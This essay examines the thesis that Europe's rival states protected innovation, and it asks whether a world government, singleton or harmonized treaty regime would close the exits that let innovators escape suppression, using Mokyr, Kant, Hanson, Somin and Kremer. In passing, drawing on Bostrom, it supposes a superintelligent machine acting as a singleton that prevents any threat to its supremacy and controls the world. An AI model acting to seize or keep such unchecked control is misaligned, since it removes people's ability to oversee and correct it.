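# Would a Politically Unified World Stop Innovating?

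## How rival states gave innovators somewhere to go

The fragmentation thesis is the claim in economic history that Europe's division into rival, independent states protected innovation there, especially in the early modern period (roughly 1450 to 1750). After the western Roman Empire fell, no ruler reunited the continent under one government. In the late eighteenth century, the historian Edward Gibbon counted twelve kingdoms, three republics and a variety of smaller states. Many economic historians think this division helps to explain why science and technology advanced so persistently in Europe, and why the Industrial Revolution began there rather than in one of the great Asian empires.

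The thesis matters beyond European history because the world may not always be divided into separate states. A world government would end that division, and a treaty that bound every country to the same rules might have much the same effect for a single technology, such as artificial intelligence. To judge how either would affect innovation, we first need to understand how division is supposed to have helped it. Joel Mokyr, an economic historian at Northwestern University who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, has written about this for more than thirty years, and he describes three mechanisms. People and ideas escaped suppression by crossing a border. Rulers tolerated novelty because a rival might profit from it. When one country did turn against innovation, another took over the lead.

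### Crossing the border

Innovators in early modern Europe had powerful enemies. Mokyr notes in *Engines of Growth*, a lecture on the origins of the Industrial Revolution, that church teaching and the accepted picture of the heavens supported each other, and that a good deal of political power rested on that picture. A new astronomy could therefore look like an attack on the ruler's authority. But many innovators also had an exit option, which is the ability of a person, firm, idea or state to escape a rule that blocks innovation, either by moving somewhere the rule does not apply or by already being there.

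Mokyr (2005), in *Mobility, Creativity, and Technological Development*, tells the stories of ten thinkers who took advantage of being able to move between rival states. One was Pierre Bayle, a sceptical French Protestant who taught at Sedan until the authorities closed his university in 1681, and then found a post in Rotterdam. In 1683 he published an attack on a history of Calvinism. The public hangman in Paris burned it, which brought it readers. The French authorities could not reach Bayle, but they jailed his brother, who died in prison. Rotterdam also restricted free thought, and Bayle lost his chair there in 1693, but his reputation across Europe let him stay in the Netherlands in peace.

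Writers who could not leave their country could still publish abroad. In a column for the economics website VoxEU, Mokyr writes that smugglers carried Galileo's banned work out of Italy and that the *Discorsi* came out in Leiden in 1638. Spinoza's publisher in Amsterdam printed "Hamburg" on a title page to mislead the censors.

None of this would have worked if the authorities had agreed on whom to silence. Mokyr calls their trouble a coordination failure, which is economists' term for when several parties could reach a goal together but fail to act together. To stamp out a heresy, every government within reach had to suppress the same people at the same time, and Europe's conservative powers disliked one another too much to do so. The papacy, the Habsburgs and the Bourbons were all Catholic but constantly at odds. In the 1550s the reactionary Pope Paul IV alienated the Habsburgs and denounced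 Cardinal Reginald Pole, who was leading the Catholic reaction in England, as a heretic. The philosopher Tommaso Campanella spent twenty-seven years in a Neapolitan jail for anti-Spanish activity, and the French court, glad of a chance to embarrass Spain, later honoured him.

The argument requires only that governments differ in what they forbid and when, not that any country be especially tolerant. Thomas Hobbes fled from England to Paris and Hugo Grotius from the Netherlands to Paris, while Descartes spent many years in the Netherlands. Escape was harder where authorities cooperated, and Mokyr singles out Spain, where Church and crown worked together closely enough to keep new ideas out. Even outside Spain, some people did not escape. Geneva burned the physician Miguel Servetus in 1553, and Rome executed Giordano Bruno in 1600. Mokyr counts such cases as exceptions. That may be right, but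 nobody can count the people who kept quiet because of these executions.

Being able to leave can protect even people who stay. According to Mokyr, by about 1700 rulers knew that their thinkers could leave, and persecution had become half-hearted. If so, flight should have become rarer. In his sample of 1,185 scientists and other creative people, the average number of moves in a lifetime fell from 4.8 for those born between 1500 and 1550 to 3.4 for those born a century later. The drop is consistent with his account but doesn't prove it, because he can seldom tell from the biographical sources whether someone moved to flee or to take a new job.

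### Rulers who feared their neighbours

A government that kept out a new technique also had to fear that a neighbour might adopt it and grow stronger. In *Creative Forces*, a 1993 essay in *Reason* magazine, Mokyr describes this fear as a powerful reason for rulers to override the guilds, clergy and other interests that opposed change.

Peter the Great, tsar of Russia from 1689 to 1725, is his usual example. Peter governed a conservative country among more advanced rivals and concluded that political survival required giving technically creative people more freedom. Rulers who thought this way attracted skilled craftsmen, helped bring in techniques from more advanced nations and financed manufacturing.

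These rulers' toleration was selective. The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Rise and Progress of the Arts and Sciences* (1742), remarked that Peter loved European arts but also admired the summary justice of the Turkish courts, and did not see how much the two conflicted. Louis XIV of France, whom Mokyr pairs with Peter, was similarly inconsistent. He gave patronage to the Dutch mathematician Christiaan Huygens but closed the university where Bayle taught. Fear of rivals leads rulers to protect innovations they expect to bring revenue, prestige or military strength. A heretic who offers none of these still needs another country to flee to. Mokyr grants that competition did not consistently lead governments to keep their most creative subjects.

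### Cardwell's Law and the relay race

Exit and rivalry do not keep any particular country inventive forever, and Mokyr doubts that anything does. Cardwell's Law, which he named after the British historian Donald Cardwell, is the observation that any one society stays technologically creative for only a short period. He thinks the cause is political. New techniques threaten people who live by the old ones, and those people eventually find laws and institutions that let them slow or stop innovation. Success tends to destroy the conditions that produced it. For example, the innovators of one generation can become the vested interest of the next.

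Mokyr (1994), in *Cardwell's Law and the Political Economy of Technological Progress*, turned the idea into a model. Groups that expect to lose from an innovation try to make the political system suppress it. He simulates this struggle with urn models, in which a ball is drawn at random and its colour changes the mix for later draws, so early results can tilt everything that follows. Under fairly general conditions, a single economy ends at an absorbing barrier, here a state of technological stagnation that it can enter but not leave. When several economies compete, each may still be subject to Cardwell's Law, but the law does not hold for the group. Such a simulation can show that the argument is internally consistent, but it cannot measure how strong the resistance to innovation is in any real society.

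Writing for general readers, Mokyr compared the process to a relay race in which each society carries the torch for a while and hands it on, and everyone benefits from the light. Having many societies makes innovation more likely to survive, provided that their institutions are independent of one another. Suppose that each of ten states has a 90 per cent chance of turning against innovation in a given period. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten do so is about 35 per cent, compared with 90 per cent if one decision covers them all. By the same reasoning, Mokyr warned that under a single global government nobody would be left to take the torch.

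Southern Europe had led the continent in the great voyages of discovery, but within a century, according to Mokyr, the Inquisition had shut much of it off from new thought. His sample of scientists and thinkers fits this account. It includes 31 people born in Spain and Portugal between 1450 and 1550 but only 14 born there between 1600 and 1750, although the whole sample is about four times as large for the later period. The number in the sample born in the Low Countries rose as Iberia declined, reaching 39 between 1550 and 1650, then fell to 14 in the next hundred years, while the number born in France rose from 89 to 175.

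These counts illustrate the pattern, but they depend on whom the editors of biographical dictionaries chose to include, and a scientist's birthplace is only a rough guide to technological leadership. Mokyr also lists seventeenth-century Holland among the technological leaders that lost their edge, though no Inquisition triumphed there. If Cardwell's Law is right, a fairly free and commercial society can also lose its lead, though less dramatically.

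### Separate governments, shared ideas

Political division alone was not enough to start an industrial revolution. As Mokyr concedes in VoxEU, India and the Middle East also spent long periods split among many rulers, and Africa was more divided still, but none of these regions industrialised first. He argues that Europe differed because it combined many governments with one market for ideas. Educated Europeans had Latin as a common language, and the printing press and better postal services spread their work. They thought of themselves as citizens of a "Republic of Letters", a community of scholars that ignored frontiers.

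The size of this audience mattered because producing new knowledge takes the same work however many people use it. A treatise on astronomy takes as long to write for fifty readers as for five thousand. The same was true of designing machines. In 1769 the manufacturer Matthew Boulton told James Watt that his steam engine was not worth making for three counties only, but was well worth making for all the world. If the continent had been divided into small states closed to one another, inventors would have had many places to take refuge but too few customers.

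The version of the thesis that Mokyr defends requires an intermediate arrangement, in which people, books and goods circulate widely among governments that make their own rules. He credits the point to Jean Baechler, an earlier theorist of European fragmentation. It follows that trade and travel can connect the world more closely without removing the protection that rival states give innovators, but common rules or a common ruler could remove it.

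### From Hume to Scheidel

Hume gave the idea its first well-known statement. His *Of the Rise and Progress of the Arts and Sciences* argues that nothing favours learning more than a number of neighbouring, independent states that trade and deal with one another. Such neighbours try to outdo each other, but Hume put more weight on how small territories limit power and intellectual authority. He thought a great reputation could stifle thought as effectively as a king could, but had less influence abroad. Descartes's philosophy became dominant in France, but foreigners found its weak points, and Newton's theory also met its severest scrutiny abroad. Hume saw China as the opposite case, a single empire under one law where nobody dared to dispute what earlier generations had accepted.

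In Hume's account, then, borders protect criticism more than they protect fugitives. His friend Gibbon added that the target of a modern tyrant's anger could easily find safe refuge elsewhere. Kant described the pressure of rivalry on rulers most plainly, in *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784). He argued that states were so closely connected that none could neglect its own cultural development without losing power and influence to the rest, and that restricting personal freedom weakened a state in the same way.

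But Kant also thought that war and armaments stunted human development and would eventually force states into a union, though he conceded that the vitality of mankind might "fall asleep" in one. Eleven years later, in *Perpetual Peace*, he wanted a peace that rested on vigorous competition among balanced powers, which he contrasted with the peace of despotism. Yet he also believed that a world republic was the rational goal, and he proposed an alliance of states as a substitute only because states would refuse anything more.

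Modern economic historians revived the idea in the early 1980s. Eric Jones wrote of a "states system" in which Europe's governments behaved somewhat like competing firms. Douglass North stressed that rulers competed for taxpayers and had to avoid alienating the best of them. Mokyr thought this emphasis on taxation was misplaced, since Britain was among both the most heavily taxed and the most successful countries in Europe. He moved the argument from money to ideas, stressing that no power was strong enough to force its orthodoxy on the whole continent.

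Walter Scheidel, a historian at Stanford, made the largest claim. The Roman Empire ruled more than 80 per cent of Europe's population, and no later power ruled more than about 20 per cent. In *Escape from Rome* (2019), Scheidel calls the lasting absence of such an empire the single most important precondition for modern economic growth. He told Stanford News, in *The absence of the Roman Empire fueled Western civilization, Stanford scholar says* (2019), that empires provided peace and stability but tended to stifle experiment and dissent in guarding the status quo. He acknowledges that the alternative was some 1,500 years full of conflict. In his Nobel lecture, *The Past and Future of Innovation* (2025), Mokyr likewise credits competition between nations with helping progress but calls it a "knife-edge problem", citing August 1914 as an example of it going wrong.

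Historians dispute how much of Europe's rise political division explains. Some give more weight to the resources of the New World or to a change in values. According to a review of Scheidel's book in Reason, his Stanford colleague Ian Morris has argued almost the opposite about large empires. The question for a politically unified world is what would be lost if division did protect innovation.

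## Forms of world unity and the exits each one closes

The losses from world unity would depend on its form. A world state and a treaty on one technology could each leave an inventor with nowhere to go, but the treaty would affect only work on that technology, and member states might be able to withdraw. To compare such arrangements, we need to distinguish the ways of escaping a rule.

### The parts of exit

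Bayle escaped by moving abroad. Galileo stayed in Italy, but his manuscript got out. An investor whose government forbids a factory can pay for one in another country. These moves achieve little unless the destination has different rules, so they all depend on some jurisdiction being free to legislate differently. A state that has accepted a common rule can recover that freedom by withdrawing.

Some of these exits can be open while others are closed. The United States Constitution of 1787 left slavery largely to the states but required free states to hand back people who had escaped from it. Crossing into a free state therefore did not make a fugitive legally safe, and many went on to Canada. Knowledge usually moves more easily than people or capital, and it can be kept in a library until the rules change, but someone who has read a forbidden design still needs a place where it is legal to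 build it.

### Five kinds of unity

A world government is a single political authority with final say over the whole world and the force to back it. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* adapts the sociologist Max Weber's definition of a state as the community that successfully claims a monopoly on legitimate violence. Today's global institutions fall well short of this. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, can withhold help with civilian nuclear power from a country it believes is building a bomb, but it has no army.

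A world government could be unitary or federal. In a unitary state, the central legislature can take back at will any powers it has handed down. In a federation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it, a constitution typically divides authority between the centre and the members, and neither can change the division alone. Federations seldom let their members leave. Abraham Lincoln called secession "legally void" in 1861, arguing that no proper government had ever provided for its own termination, and Skoutaris (2024) observes that most federal systems likewise protect themselves against secession. A confederation is looser, since its members may legally leave and its centre has only the authority they delegate to it.

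The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) uses a broader concept. It defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and control major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could qualify. A moral code could also qualify if its followers favoured one another so strongly that everyone else gained by joining, and if it was detailed enough to coordinate the whole world. But a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach. The definition requires ultimate control but does not specify how much a singleton regulates.

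The other two kinds of unity need no supreme authority. In a harmonized regime, independent states adopt common, binding rules on one technology, as they did when they agreed to phase out CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. In de facto convergence, independent states end up with nearly the same rules although no authority or treaty requires it. Assadi points to the similar restrictions on human cloning in very different countries. In *Will World Government Rot?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson sees convergence in fields from medicine and finance to aviation. He thinks a likely cause is that policy-makers now belong to an integrated global community and are reluctant to stray far from its consensus.

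The table shows which exits each arrangement closes. An exit counts as closed if using it no longer gets anyone away from the rule, even if people are still free to travel.

| Form of unity | People move | Knowledge moves | Capital moves | A jurisdiction legislates differently | A state withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitary world state | Closed to any world law | Closed to any world law | Closed to any world law | Only while the centre permits it | Closed |
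| World federation | Open on matters left to members | Open on matters left to members | Open on matters left to members | Open on matters left to members | Usually closed |
| Singleton | Closed wherever it chooses to regulate | Closed wherever it chooses to regulate | Closed wherever it chooses to regulate | Only while it permits this | Closed if leaving threatens its supremacy |
| Harmonized regime | Closed for one technology | Closed for use, perhaps open for study | Closed for one technology | Closed to members for one technology | Depends on the treaty |
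| De facto convergence | Closed while the rules match | Closed for use while the rules match | Closed while the rules match | Open but little used | Nothing to withdraw from |

Foreign countries can also help a stagnant society even if nobody leaves it. Rivals may overtake or invade it, their techniques may spread to it, and their success may inspire its reformers. Bostrom lists these processes alongside emigration and warns that none of them would operate in a bad singleton. He suggests that a good singleton might deliberately maintain a variety of societies within itself.

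### Counting decisions instead of governments

The fragmentation thesis is best read as a claim about the number of independent decisions rather than the number of governments, because independent decisions protect innovators. Decisions are independent when each authority could allow something even if all the others forbade it. Europe's Catholic rulers shared a creed and many prohibitions, yet Campanella went from a Neapolitan jail to honours at the French court. In some harder cases, the number of governments differs greatly from the number of independent decisions.

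In a world federation that leaves technology law to its members, each member decides independently what to allow. An inventor whose own state bans her work can take it to another, and her backers can follow. A unitary world state that let its provinces make technology law would work much the same day to day, but the central government could end the arrangement with a single vote. A federation's constitution makes that harder, though not impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that power often drifts towards the centre when a federal court settles disputes about who may decide what.

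A singleton might forbid only war. Bostrom describes a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background conditions, such as security, and is otherwise almost undetectable in daily life. Under such a machine, states could write their own technology laws, and people, knowledge and capital could move between them. Rulers would no longer have the fear of conquest that drove Peter the Great to import foreign techniques, but they might still compete for trade, revenue and prestige.

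The states would also stay free only as long as the singleton chose not to intervene. In the earlier example of ten states that decide independently, the chance that all of them turn against innovation was about 35 per cent. Suppose the singleton has a 20 per cent chance of imposing a worldwide ban in the same period. The chance that innovation stops everywhere is then 20 per cent plus 35 per cent of the remaining 80, or about 48 per cent.

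A harmonized regime is not quite worldwide if one small state stays out. If nine of the ten states decide as a bloc and the tenth decides alone, the chance of a worldwide halt is 81 per cent, compared with 90 per cent if all ten act together. This assumes the holdout is no more open to innovation than the rest. A state that stayed out because it wanted the technology would lower the chance further, at least for a while.

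How much a small holdout can do depends on the innovation. A single printer in Leiden could publish Galileo, but Boulton did not think Watt's engine was worth making for only three counties. A technology that needs a large market or expensive equipment may fail in a small country, especially if the regime's members refuse to buy the product or threaten to cut off trade and aid.

A world of many states with identical laws is the hardest case to judge. While the laws match, an inventor barred in one state has nowhere else to go. Whether that lasts depends on why they match. If each legislature decided independently, any of them could change its mind without waiting for the others. If legislators copy one another or fear standing out, as Hanson suspects, all the laws may reflect little more than one decision. For ten states that follow a common consensus half the time and decide independently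 the other half, the chance of a worldwide halt is about 62 per cent. The percentages in all these examples are invented, but they show how shared decisions can remove protection even when every government survives. To judge how independent the laws are, we would need to know whether one state would change its law while the others kept theirs, which the laws themselves don't show.

### Kant's league of free states

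Kant wanted to end war without merging states. *Perpetual Peace* compares states that have no common law with individuals who have no government. Each is a danger to its neighbours, and winning a war does not establish who is right. Kant thought reason favoured a common government for states, like the one individuals have accepted, but he saw difficulties beyond the unwillingness of states. Many nations under one lawgiver would be a single nation, which contradicts the idea of a law between nations. States also already have legal constitutions, unlike lawless individuals, so others have no right to force them under a wider one.

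Kant instead proposed a "league of peace" that would try to end all wars, whereas a peace treaty ends only one. The league would protect each member's freedom without ruling them or subjecting them to laws backed by force. It could start with one powerful and enlightened republic and grow as other states joined. Kant admitted that war might still break out.

Such a league would close very few exits. Members would keep their own laws, and nobody could force them to stay. Kant also wanted a limited right of hospitality, under which a state could turn a foreigner away only if this would not cause his destruction. Foreigners would have no right to settle, but a fugitive in real danger would have somewhere to go.

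Kant was much more hostile to a universal monarchy, in which one power absorbs all the others. He thought that laws lose their force as a government extends its range, and that a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) finds two objections here, that a world government would be tyrannical and that it would be too remote to be effective. A tyrannical world government might suppress new techniques everywhere, but one too remote to enforce its laws would have trouble enforcing a ban.

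Scholars disagree about whether Kant's warning covers every world state. Pauline Kleingeld, in *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004), connects it to a union of states formed by coercion. Fang (2024), in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State*, replies that Kant knew most states had begun in violence and did not think this doomed them to despotism. On Fang's reading, even a voluntary world republic would risk despotism, because its politics would be too far from most people's lives to hold their attention and its rulers would have no rivals. Public attention and rivals both help ordinary states to reform.

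The point about rivals brings Kant close to the fragmentation thesis. Fang cites his *Conjectural Beginning of Human History*, where Kant wrote that only the danger of war still moderated despotism, because a powerful state needs wealth and the enterprise that produces it needs freedom. In the passage on universal monarchy, Kant blames despotism on the growing reach of the government and prefers a peace that rests on competition among balanced powers, but he does not say that rivals make rulers more tolerant. Fang draws that claim from Kant's other essays, so it is a reconstruction, though a plausible one. If it is right, a singleton that forbade only war would also remove part of what keeps rulers tolerant, even if it never interfered with technology.

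### Deudney's union without a master

Kant's league leaves its members free but cannot guarantee peace. The political scientist Daniel Deudney thinks a stronger union could restrain states without dominating them. In *The Philadelphian system* (1995), he argues that people need protection from despotism at home as well as from war with other states. Anarchy, where no authority stands above the parties, exposes them to war, while hierarchy, where order comes from subordination, exposes them to despotism by whoever is at the top. Deudney coined the word "negarchy" for an alternative in which the parties create order by restraining one another.

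His historical example is the American union from 1787 to 1861. It was neither a state in Weber's sense, because the central government had no monopoly on legitimate violence, nor a system of independent states, because its members had too little autonomy. The constitution combined powers to act with powers to prevent action. Each state had an equal vote in the Senate, for instance, which James Madison described as a means of preserving the states' remaining sovereignty.

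A world union on this model could forbid its members to fight each other while letting each make its own decisions about technology. Its many vetoes would make a worldwide ban on a technology hard to pass, but also hard to repeal once passed.

In his later book *Bounding Power*, Deudney concludes that security now requires a mutually restraining world government, because technological change has enlarged the area within which people must restrain violence. Takashi Inoguchi (2008), reviewing the book, objects that Deudney does not explain how to create such a government without violence or a hardening hierarchy. In *The Philadelphian System and International Federalism*, Marquis and Coyne reject the idea that the American arrangement could work internationally.

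The history of the American union gives some support to these doubts. It lasted about seventy years before eleven states tried to leave, and the rest fought a war to keep them in. A world union would also lack the fear of foreign powers that helped unite the states.

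## The argument that a unified world would stop innovating

In his 1993 essay for Reason, Mokyr concluded that economic progress would sooner or later end under a central global government, however benevolent and enlightened, because no other society would be free to take over when the leading one stopped innovating. He was worried about the coordination of policies, institutions and laws, and had no objection to trade or the exchange of ideas.

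### Mokyr's premises

Mokyr began with the other sources of growth. When countries remove trade barriers and let workers and capital go wherever they earn most, incomes rise, but each further step brings less than the last. He thought only technology escapes such diminishing returns. A unified world would therefore need continual invention to keep growing, and he argued that invention would fail:

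1. Every society, left on its own, sooner or later turns against innovation. This is Cardwell's Law.
2. A world with one set of institutions and laws is, in the relevant sense, one society.
3. So when that society turns against innovation, nobody is left to take over, and technological progress ends everywhere.

The conclusion also requires the turn against innovation to last, since a society that recovered by itself would need no successor. Mokyr's nearest historical parallels are the Roman Empire and late imperial China, where he thinks only outsiders disturbed the stagnation.

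In *Technological Inertia in Economic History*, Mokyr attributes Cardwell's Law to intellectuals who oppose new technology on principle, as well as to vested interests. The *Reason* essay gives examples of successful resistance. The rulers of Tokugawa Japan and Communist Albania closed their countries to the outside world. The emperor Tiberius reportedly executed a man who claimed to have invented unbreakable glass, because he feared for his own interests in glassmaking. Craft guilds made existing methods compulsory. Mokyr thought democracies were vulnerable too, and counted environmentalists, product-liability lawyers and trade unions among the sources of resistance in his own time.

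A single government can also end a line of work by losing interest in it. In the early fifteenth century, China's Ming dynasty sent out long-distance voyages at enormous expense, then stopped them when the court's preferences changed. In *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions*, the economic historian Mark Koyama (2021) reports Scheidel's view that this is how a monopolist makes decisions. European states kept exploring because each had rivals who might get there first.

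### Hanson on decay

Robin Hanson raises a similar worry without relying on Cardwell's Law. In his post on Overcoming Bias, he observes that some kinds of system accumulate improvements over time, while others "rot", meaning they become rigid and decline. He asks which kind a world government would be.

Software is Hanson's clearest case of rot. As programmers add features and adapt a program to new machines, parts that used to be separate come to depend on one another. This makes each further change harder, so the program changes less. Reorganising the code helps for a while, but the owners of large systems almost always eventually discard them and write new ones. Legal systems also become more complex and harder to change, older firms grow more slowly than young ones, and whole empires rise and fall. Industries with many different suppliers keep innovating, but they do so much less when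 a few firms dominate or when regulators coordinate strict rules worldwide, as he thinks happened with nuclear power.

These analogies do not all support the same conclusion. Hanson notes that a firm's risk of dying does not seem to depend on its age, so slower growth need not lead to collapse. He also notes that the emperor Justinian simplified the Roman legal code, so a single authority can sometimes repair its own rules. The Earth's biosphere has no outside competitor, but it has kept accumulating innovations because organisms and species compete within it. Hanson leaves open whether global governance is more like the biosphere or a single organism, and whether it could avoid rot by staying simple and modular.

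The decay of a program or a firm does limited harm because somebody else can build a replacement while the old one is still running. Nobody could easily build a replacement for a world government while it was still in power, which counts against having one.

### Somin on competition between governments

In an essay for the Cato Institute, the legal scholar Ilya Somin argues that states now compete for investment, trade and productive workers, which limits how heavily they can tax and regulate. Competition also rewards governments that find better policies, as it did in nineteenth-century Britain and, more recently, in the fast-growing "Asian Tigers", and other countries can then see what worked. Somin thinks the example of the West helped bring down communism in Eastern Europe. A world government would have no other states to learn from or lose its people to.

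Somin illustrates the difference this might make with the 15 per cent minimum tax on multinational firms proposed by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Some 140 governments endorsed it, but he expected many not to pass the necessary laws. A world government could probably impose the same tax, or a much heavier one. The example concerns taxation, and Somin offers little direct evidence about technology.

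Somin particularly emphasizes people's ability to "vote with their feet". Someone who moves to another country chooses the laws she will live under, so she has good reason to learn about them. A single ballot almost never changes an election result, so most voters sensibly pay little attention. Somin grants that a world government might remove barriers to migration and so give people more choice on matters it left to the regions, but he doubts it would.

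Somin's worst case is a democratic world government that becomes a dictatorship. Even if the chance of this were only 1 per cent each year, the chance of it happening within a century would be about 63 per cent. Somin gives the figure as 37 per cent, which is actually the chance that the democracy survives.

His argument about competition is easier to accept than Mokyr's because it requires only that governments perform worse when nobody can leave, not that every society turn against innovation. But it establishes less, since worse policies might slow innovation without ending it.

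### How much protection do numbers give?

A simple model, which like the earlier ten-state examples is only an illustration with invented probabilities, extends them to other numbers of states. If each of N independent jurisdictions blocks a technology with probability p, the chance that all of them block it is p^N. If there is a probability c that they all copy a single decision, and they otherwise decide independently, the chance of a worldwide block becomes c·p + (1 − c)·p^N.

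| Number of jurisdictions (N) | p = 0.9, all independent | p = 0.9, copying half the time (c = 0.5) | p = 0.5, all independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| 4 | 66% | 78% | 6% |
| 10 | 35% | 62% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 45% | almost 0% |

If fifty states decide independently, a worldwide block is very unlikely even when each state is strongly inclined to impose one. But if the states all copy one decision half the time, the risk is at least 45 per cent however many states there are. Ten states that copied only a tenth of the time would face a risk of about 40 per cent, which is lower than the risk for fifty states that copied half the time.

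As a compromise, Mokyr suggested in 1993 that the best outcome might be a "Global County" of a few large "villages", such as Europe, North America and the Pacific, each open to trade but with its own institutions. The blocs would have to remain separate, hold together internally and compete peacefully. In the model, four blocs (the row for four jurisdictions) are fairly safe if each has a 50 per cent chance of blocking a technology, but not if each has a 90 per cent chance. If Mokyr is right that societies almost inevitably turn against innovation, the higher figure seems more apt, at least over long periods, and his compromise looks risky.

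The risk of a worldwide block accumulates over time if states decide afresh in each period and any such block is permanent. With p at 0.9 and full independence, ten states would have about a 99 per cent chance of a permanent halt within ten periods. Fifty states would have about a 5 per cent chance within ten periods and a 40 per cent chance within a hundred. On these assumptions, dividing the world delays permanent stagnation without ruling it out.

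### Is Cardwell's Law a law?

The 90 per cent figure stands in for Cardwell's Law, which may not be a law. Human Progress, in *Cardwell's Cage and How to Break Free*, quotes Donald Cardwell's observation that "no nation has been very creative for more than an historically short period." This describes the past and does not specify how long a short period is, so a country that has been inventive for two centuries does not refute it, because its creative period could still end.

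Many of the usual cases also don't show that a unified world would stop inventing, or nearly so, as it must for Mokyr's argument to succeed. Holland and Britain lost their lead, but a country that falls behind may still invent a good deal, and a unified world would have no lead to lose. Both countries could also draw on foreign techniques after their decline, which a unified world could not do. Rome and late imperial China are better parallels, but they are only two cases, and neither had modern science.

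Koyama has stressed political division in his own work, but he has similar reservations about the wider literature. He says that economic historians do not yet know how much division "mattered", and that much of their work rests on comparing Europe with China. India and the Middle East have received less attention. Even the contrast with China is less sharp than it looks, because China was often divided and at war before 1683.

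Mokyr's essay also contains a test of the law. He reported that many people thought the United States of 1993 was about to succumb to it, after losing ground in cars and consumer electronics. Instead, software made American productivity soar, as the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey recounts in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (2025). A defender of the law could reply that foreign competition, which a unified world would lack, helped the Americans recover. Mokyr himself credits foreign competition with improving their car industry.

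Mokyr doesn't seem to think decline is unavoidable now, either. In his Nobel lecture, he lists four conditions that favour innovation. Talented people need rewards and freedom from threats when they are eccentric or challenge accepted views. The market for ideas must be open, with nobody dominating it. Creative people must be able to live where they are most productive. Government should be neither too controlling nor too absent. He argues that such conditions explain past progress and hold even more strongly today, though he adds that a lot could go wrong. In principle, a world government could satisfy all four.

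The argument does not need a strict law, though. If a unified world had just a 1 per cent chance each year of turning against innovation permanently, it would have about a 63 per cent chance of doing so within a century, as in Somin's example of dictatorship. This weaker premise is much more plausible than Cardwell's Law, as long as a permanent turn is possible.

### Competition inside one state

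Another objection concerns Mokyr's premise that common institutions make the world one society. Firms and regions already compete within countries, and this competition might keep a unified world inventive without rival states. Mokyr makes a version of this point in his lecture, saying that individual firms may run out of ideas but young, "hungry" firms replace them.

Frey's history of computing offers some support. Silicon Valley, where inventors moved from one start-up to another, outperformed the more hierarchical firms along Route 128 in New England, although both regions were under the same federal government. That government also opened markets to newcomers by forcing IBM to sell its hardware and software separately and by breaking up the telephone company AT&T shortly before the commercial internet took off. The Soviet Union tried to build its own Silicon Valley at Zelenograd, on the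 edge of Moscow, but government officials directed the work and it failed. Each superpower was one state, so the number of states cannot explain why their results differed.

But competition between firms does not help against a law that binds them all. A new company can replace a complacent one, but neither can sell a product that the government has banned. Competition between firms may also be no substitute for rivalry between states. According to Mokyr, nothing stimulated American research and development after 1957 as much as the fear of falling behind the Soviet Union, which had launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that year.

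Regions that make their own laws could offer a way around a bad law. But Somin observes that central power has tended to grow in the United States, Canada and Australia despite their federal constitutions, and that crises often speed this up. Frey sees a similar trend in China, where provincial experiments were once vital but have declined as Beijing has taken back control. He also cites the economists Germán Gutiérrez and Thomas Philippon, who attribute much of the growing concentration of American industry to established firms lobbying for favourable rules.

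Mokyr's premise is therefore too strong as he states it, because a state can contain many independent experiments. A world state could too, as long as its central government tolerated the results. But it would have no foreign rivals to discourage it from interfering too much, as the United States and China have had.

### A larger population produces more ideas

Some economists would expect a unified world to invent more, because it would bring more people together. A large population can spread the cost of an invention widely, as Boulton hoped to do with Watt's engine, and it also contains more potential inventors. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, models this by assuming that each person's chance of inventing something does not depend on the size of the population. Technology then grows at a rate of g × P, where P is the population and g is research productivity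 per person, so doubling the population doubles the growth rate.

Kremer, an economist, assumes that for most of history the available technology limited how many people the land could feed. If so, the population's growth rate should have risen in proportion to its size. He finds that it roughly did, until growth slowed in recent decades.

He also uses a natural experiment. When the ice caps melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut off the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and small Flinders Island from one another. The larger regions could support more people and so should have advanced faster. By 1500, the Old World had the most advanced technology and about 4.9 people per square kilometre. The Americas came next, with cities, agriculture and about 0.4 people per square kilometre. Australians were hunter-gatherers. Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and could no longer make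 bone tools. The people of Flinders Island had died out. If population made no difference, the chance of the four inhabited regions ending up in this order would have been 1 in 24.

Population size matters even more in a later model, from *Greater than the sum of its parts?*, because small populations invent fewer tools and lose more of them. In this model, the number of tools combining earlier ones that a population can sustain rises with the fourth power of its size, so one population of 2N people would sustain eight times as many as two separate populations of N people put together.

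These results support contact between people more than they support a common government. Kremer notes that Belgium is small but uses techniques from all over the world. The Old World, which ranked first in his comparison, never had a single ruler. A world state would increase the effective population only if it removed barriers to contact, such as restrictions on trade and migration, that separate states would have kept. Even then, it might reduce research productivity. If unification connected 10 per cent more people but worldwide rules cut productivity per person by 20 per cent, technology would grow 12 per cent more slowly.

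Kremer accepts that political and economic institutions matter a lot over shorter periods and in comparisons between countries. He leaves them out of his model because their effects may average out over very long periods. In a divided world, good institutions in one country can offset bad ones in another. If a unified world's institutions got worse, it would have no other countries to offset them and would have to rely on its own institutions improving again.

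Too much contact can also hinder innovation. In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) asked groups of six people to develop a virtual remedy for a virus. Each person had 72 attempts at combining ingredients. Successful combinations unlocked new ingredients along two separate paths, and the best remedies required discoveries from both. In some groups, everyone saw all the others' results after each attempt. In the other groups, people worked in pairs and occasionally visited other pairs.

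The fully connected groups did better at first, but their members copied whoever was ahead and became stuck on one path. None of these groups made the key discoveries on both paths, while seven of the twelve partly connected groups did. Evidence from outside the laboratory is similar. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* finds that after the Second World War, Go players used the widest variety of openings when they belonged to many small communities. Variety declined as the communities merged, though more varied openings do not necessarily mean better play.

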